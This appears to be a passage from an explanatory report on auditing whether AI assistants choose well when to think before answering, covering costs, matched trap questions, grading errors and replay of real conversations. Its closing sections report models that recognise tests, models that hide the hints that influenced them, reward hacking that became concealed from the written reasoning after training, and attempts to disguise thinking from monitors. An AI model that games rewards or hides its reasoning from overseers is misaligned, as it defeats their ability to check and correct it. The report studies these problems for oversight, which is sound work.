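If a mistake costs $1, the detector's loss is $11.17 − $14.96 = −$3.79 per 1,000 questions, so triage is worth using. If a mistake costs $10, the loss is $106.53 − $104.60 = $1.93, so the system should think about every question. A developer therefore has to calculate the loss separately for questions about trivia and questions about medicines.

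### Testing the choice on matched questions

To improve the triage, the developer also has to know which questions trigger thinking. One useful measure is the gap between how often the system thinks on trap questions and how often it thinks on closely matched plain questions. A system that thinks on 80% of the traps and 10% of the plain versions has a gap of 70 points. A system that always thinks, or never does, has a gap of zero. Li and colleagues' selectivity metric applies the same comparison to answers.

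A model that reliably answers a trap correctly without thinking has no need to think about it, so the developer shouldn't aim for the widest possible gap. Instead, the developer should run each question several times each with thinking on, with thinking off, and with the model free to choose. The developer should then look for traps that the model chose to answer directly and got wrong, but usually gets right with thinking on.

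Althoubi points out that comparing the two forced modes is meaningful only if both are about equally likely to produce an answer that a program can grade. Long thinking can reach the token limit before the model answers, and for this reason the thinking mode returned slightly fewer answers on competition mathematics. If the grader counts a missing answer as wrong, thinking will look less accurate than it is.

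A model may also keep thinking after its thinking mode is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, told not to think, still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition problem and used the word "wait" 646 times across the set. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode wrote 1,729 tokens and never used it that way. This leftover thinking makes the direct mode look better than a true direct answer would, as does the disguised thinking that some training methods encourage. Limiting the length of direct answers helps, and the limit can be strict for questions that look easy. Outside testers can't run the direct mode at all on GPT-6.2 Astra, because it rejects requests to turn thinking off.

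Famous trick questions distort the results too. A model that has memorised the answer to the car-wash question will get it right immediately, which makes it seem good at judging when to deliberate. The developer can write new questions with the same structure, keep them unpublished, and compare the model's scores on the new and famous questions. If it does much better on the famous ones, memory probably explains the difference.

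Even unpublished tests become less informative as developers use them to improve their models. OpenAI found that its older safety tests had become too easy and built harder ones around cases its models were still handling poorly. It warns that error rates on these tests don't represent those in ordinary use, so measuring ordinary use requires the kinds of questions people usually ask.

### An audit of real questions

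A company that runs an assistant could audit its triage in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of questions that the system answered directly.
2. Run each one again with thinking on, including the earlier conversation.
3. Set aside the pairs in which the two answers agree in substance.
4. Show the remaining pairs to judges in random order, without the thinking or any label.

In the third step, an added warning has to count as a change. The answers "eight tablets" and "eight tablets, including any paracetamol in your cold remedy" give the same number, but only the second warns the person that the remedy counts towards the limit.

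Suppose the company samples 2,000 questions, and the judges find that thinking improved 24 answers and worsened six. The net gain is 18 in 2,000, or 0.9 points. Its margin of error depends mainly on the 30 answers that changed for better or worse:

standard error = √(improved + worsened − (improved − worsened)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error here is √(30 − 0.16) ÷ 2,000, or about 0.27 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gain, from about 0.4 to 1.4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

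Testing both methods on the same questions makes the audit much more precise. If the company had instead compared 2,000 direct answers with 2,000 deliberated answers to different questions, and found 97.0% and 97.9% right, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 1.9 points.

At 0.62 cents per question, as in the earlier example, a gain of 0.9 points means that thinking about all these questions would cost about 69 cents for each mistake prevented. Given the interval around that gain, the cost could be anywhere from 43 cents to $1.70. That is cheap for questions about medicines but probably too much for trivia, so the judges should also record what the 24 improved answers were about.

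A model may give a different answer the second time even if thinking has no effect. In a random sample, such changes are as likely to help as to hurt, so they cancel out on average, though they increase both the number of answers that improve and the number that get worse. A sample of complaints includes the first answers because they were bad, so the second ones will tend to look better whether or not the model thinks first. This is one reason the five Claude Code transcripts couldn't show how much harm skipped thinking did. Running each question twice without thinking would show how many answers change by chance.

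The company should also sample questions that the system thought about before answering, and have it answer them again without thinking first. That would show how much of the thinking was unnecessary and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Errors in automated grading

Companies often use another model as the judge, which makes large audits affordable but introduces new errors. A Google DeepMind team ran automated graders on 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from Google's AI Studio and cautioned that many of the problems the graders flagged were probably false alarms.

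As with the trap detector, most of a grader's warnings are false when serious faults are rare. If 0.1% of answers have a serious fault, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of good answers, only about 8% of its warnings will be correct.

Graders can also disagree systematically. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes three automated methods that judged whether a model had acknowledged a hint that influenced its answer. On the same 10,276 cases, their overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the reference answers in MMLU, the set of exam questions, are wrong, which could obscure a gain of 0.9 points.

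On trap questions, the grader may also fall for the trap. A model that would recommend walking to the car wash may mark a change from "walk" to "drive" as a mistake. Describing the trap to the grader can backfire, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. Graders may also score longer answers higher, which could favour whichever mode writes more.

In the example above, people could judge all 30 decisive pairs and a random sample of the 1,970 pairs that the grader set aside as unchanged. If they checked 300 of those and found no overlooked differences, the grader might still have missed differences in as many as 1% of the 1,970, or about 20 pairs, which is slightly more than the net gain.

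### Rare mistakes that do serious harm

The 1% comes from a calculation. If each case has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if 3,000 cases contain no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million questions. To bring this upper limit down to one in 200,000, an auditor would need 600,000 cases without a failure.

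The limit is much worse for uncommon topics. If 1% of questions are about medicines, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them. Even if there are no failures among those 30, the failure rate on questions about medicines could still be almost 10%.

An auditor therefore has to sample some topics more heavily than their share of use, most obviously medicines, children, money and actions that the assistant can't undo. Within each topic, the auditor could also take extra questions from longer conversations, where an earlier message may change the answer.

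Results from such a sample need weighting before they describe ordinary use:

overall rate = share of topic 1 × failure rate of topic 1 + share of topic 2 × failure rate of topic 2 + ...

For example, if questions about medicines make up 1% of real use, and direct answers fail on 0.5% of them and 0.1% of all others, the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.10%. An auditor who took 3,000 questions from each group and pooled the results would report 0.3%. OpenAI makes a cruder correction in a test for gender bias. The test's prompts are meant to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so OpenAI divides the result by ten. An auditor who knows each topic's share of real use doesn't need such a guess.

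A program can help find the questions worth checking. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable examples for safety tests. But a classifier could miss the same questions the triage misses, such as "How many can I take?", which mentions neither a medicine nor a danger. Part of the sample should therefore stay random.

Some failures will be too rare to find even this way. The developer can test for those by writing the situation into the test, as in the matched conversations that mention a cold remedy or honey and lemon. Like the trap benchmarks, such a test doesn't show how often the situation arises in real use.

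### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

OpenAI has already run a similar audit, though it didn't test triage. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it took conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write another. It then labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated, for instance, that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million before OpenAI's other safeguards catch any.

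OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how well such forecasts work. The company analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, and it checked them afterwards. Across all the releases it studied, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. If a behaviour occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about seven. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

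Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all conversations from some traditional tests. This matters for triage because a model that recognises a test might think more carefully than it would for a real user.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show whether the user would have corrected a wrong assumption. People's requests may change when a new model arrives. The conversations leave out everyone who refused to share their data, and those people might ask more sensitive questions.

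OpenAI compared a new model with an old one and looked for deception and breaches of its policies, not for replies that missed a trap in the question. The main limit of this comparison for this question is that both models think before they answer. To check whether a model chooses well when to think, OpenAI would have to regenerate each reply twice with the same model, once with thinking and once without, and judge which reply served the person better.

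Outsiders could do a rougher version with public data. OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and, according to OpenAI, explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified transcripts. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That may be accurate enough to show that an assistant often misses traps, but not to detect a small change from one model to the next.

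### Did the thinking change the answer?

Reading a model's thinking for signs of care may be an unreliable check. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that such signs are common in any model trained to think. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, against 3–15% for comparable models without that training. Admissions of uncertainty appeared in 25–85%, against 4–28%. A passage that begins with "wait" may therefore reflect the model's training more than any actual reconsideration. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the thinking began.

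Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with single numbers. Young describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it, or inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

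For the paracetamol question, a tester could find the sentence in the thinking that mentions the cold remedy, delete it, and have the model continue from there 20 times, then do the same with the sentence left in. If 18 of 20 answers warn about the remedy with the sentence and only 6 do without it, the sentence made the warning more likely. If 18 warn about it either way, the model would probably have given the warning anyway.

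This test can underestimate the value of thinking, because the model can identify the remedy again after the deletion. It can also overestimate that value if the edited text is so unnatural that it disrupts the model's answer. Deleting an unimportant sentence of similar length would show how much the editing itself affects the answer.

Many audits don't need to identify which sentence of the thinking helped. If thinking reliably improves answers to a certain kind of question, a developer can switch it on for those questions without knowing this. The detail matters when somebody relies on the thinking as an explanation or wants to know how short it could be.

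### What overseers can learn from written thinking

A direct answer gives an overseer no reasoning to inspect. This is a reason to think first even when it doesn't improve the answer, because the text may reveal a bad motive or a wrong assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card reports that automated monitors that could read a model's thinking detected relevant behaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The monitors that could read the thinking also generally did better when it was longer. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Some of them plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that the model used it.

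The argument is weak for the question about centimetres in a metre, because anyone can check the answer directly. It is stronger when an assistant takes actions. If it texts the wrong Sam, its thinking may show whether it considered that there were two people with that name.

But written thinking can also give false reassurance. Apollo Research's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in monitoring it, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Young tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements about three times as often in the thinking as in the answers, so the thinking was still the better place to look. Longer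 thinking doesn't necessarily reveal more, though. In an earlier study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, thinking that didn't acknowledge a hint was longer on average than thinking that did.

Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

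| | Result |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the thinking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the thinking didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the thinking would have concluded that the model was hacking less, when it was probably hacking more. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the thinking, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

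If a developer trains a model to check for traps by rewarding thinking that mentions a possible trap, the model may learn to mention traps without looking for them. Rewarding better answers avoids that particular problem.

The length penalties described earlier target how much a model writes rather than what it writes, so Google's result doesn't show that they do the same damage. But shorter thinking may leave less for a monitor to use. Monitors did substantially worse with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5 on two groups of tests, and the newer model's thinking was also much shorter on those tests. OpenAI suspects that grading problems caused much of the monitors' decline. A developer who trains a model to think less should repeat the monitoring tests afterwards.

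An overseer must also consider whether a model could deliberately disguise its thinking. OpenAI tested this by asking GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow rules about its thinking, such as avoiding certain words. When the thinking was 10,000 characters long, the model succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better at following such rules than OpenAI's.

Future models may do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets the model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If such a model produced no thinking tokens, that would no longer show that it had answered without deliberating. Matched questions and blind judging would still work because they depend only on the answers.
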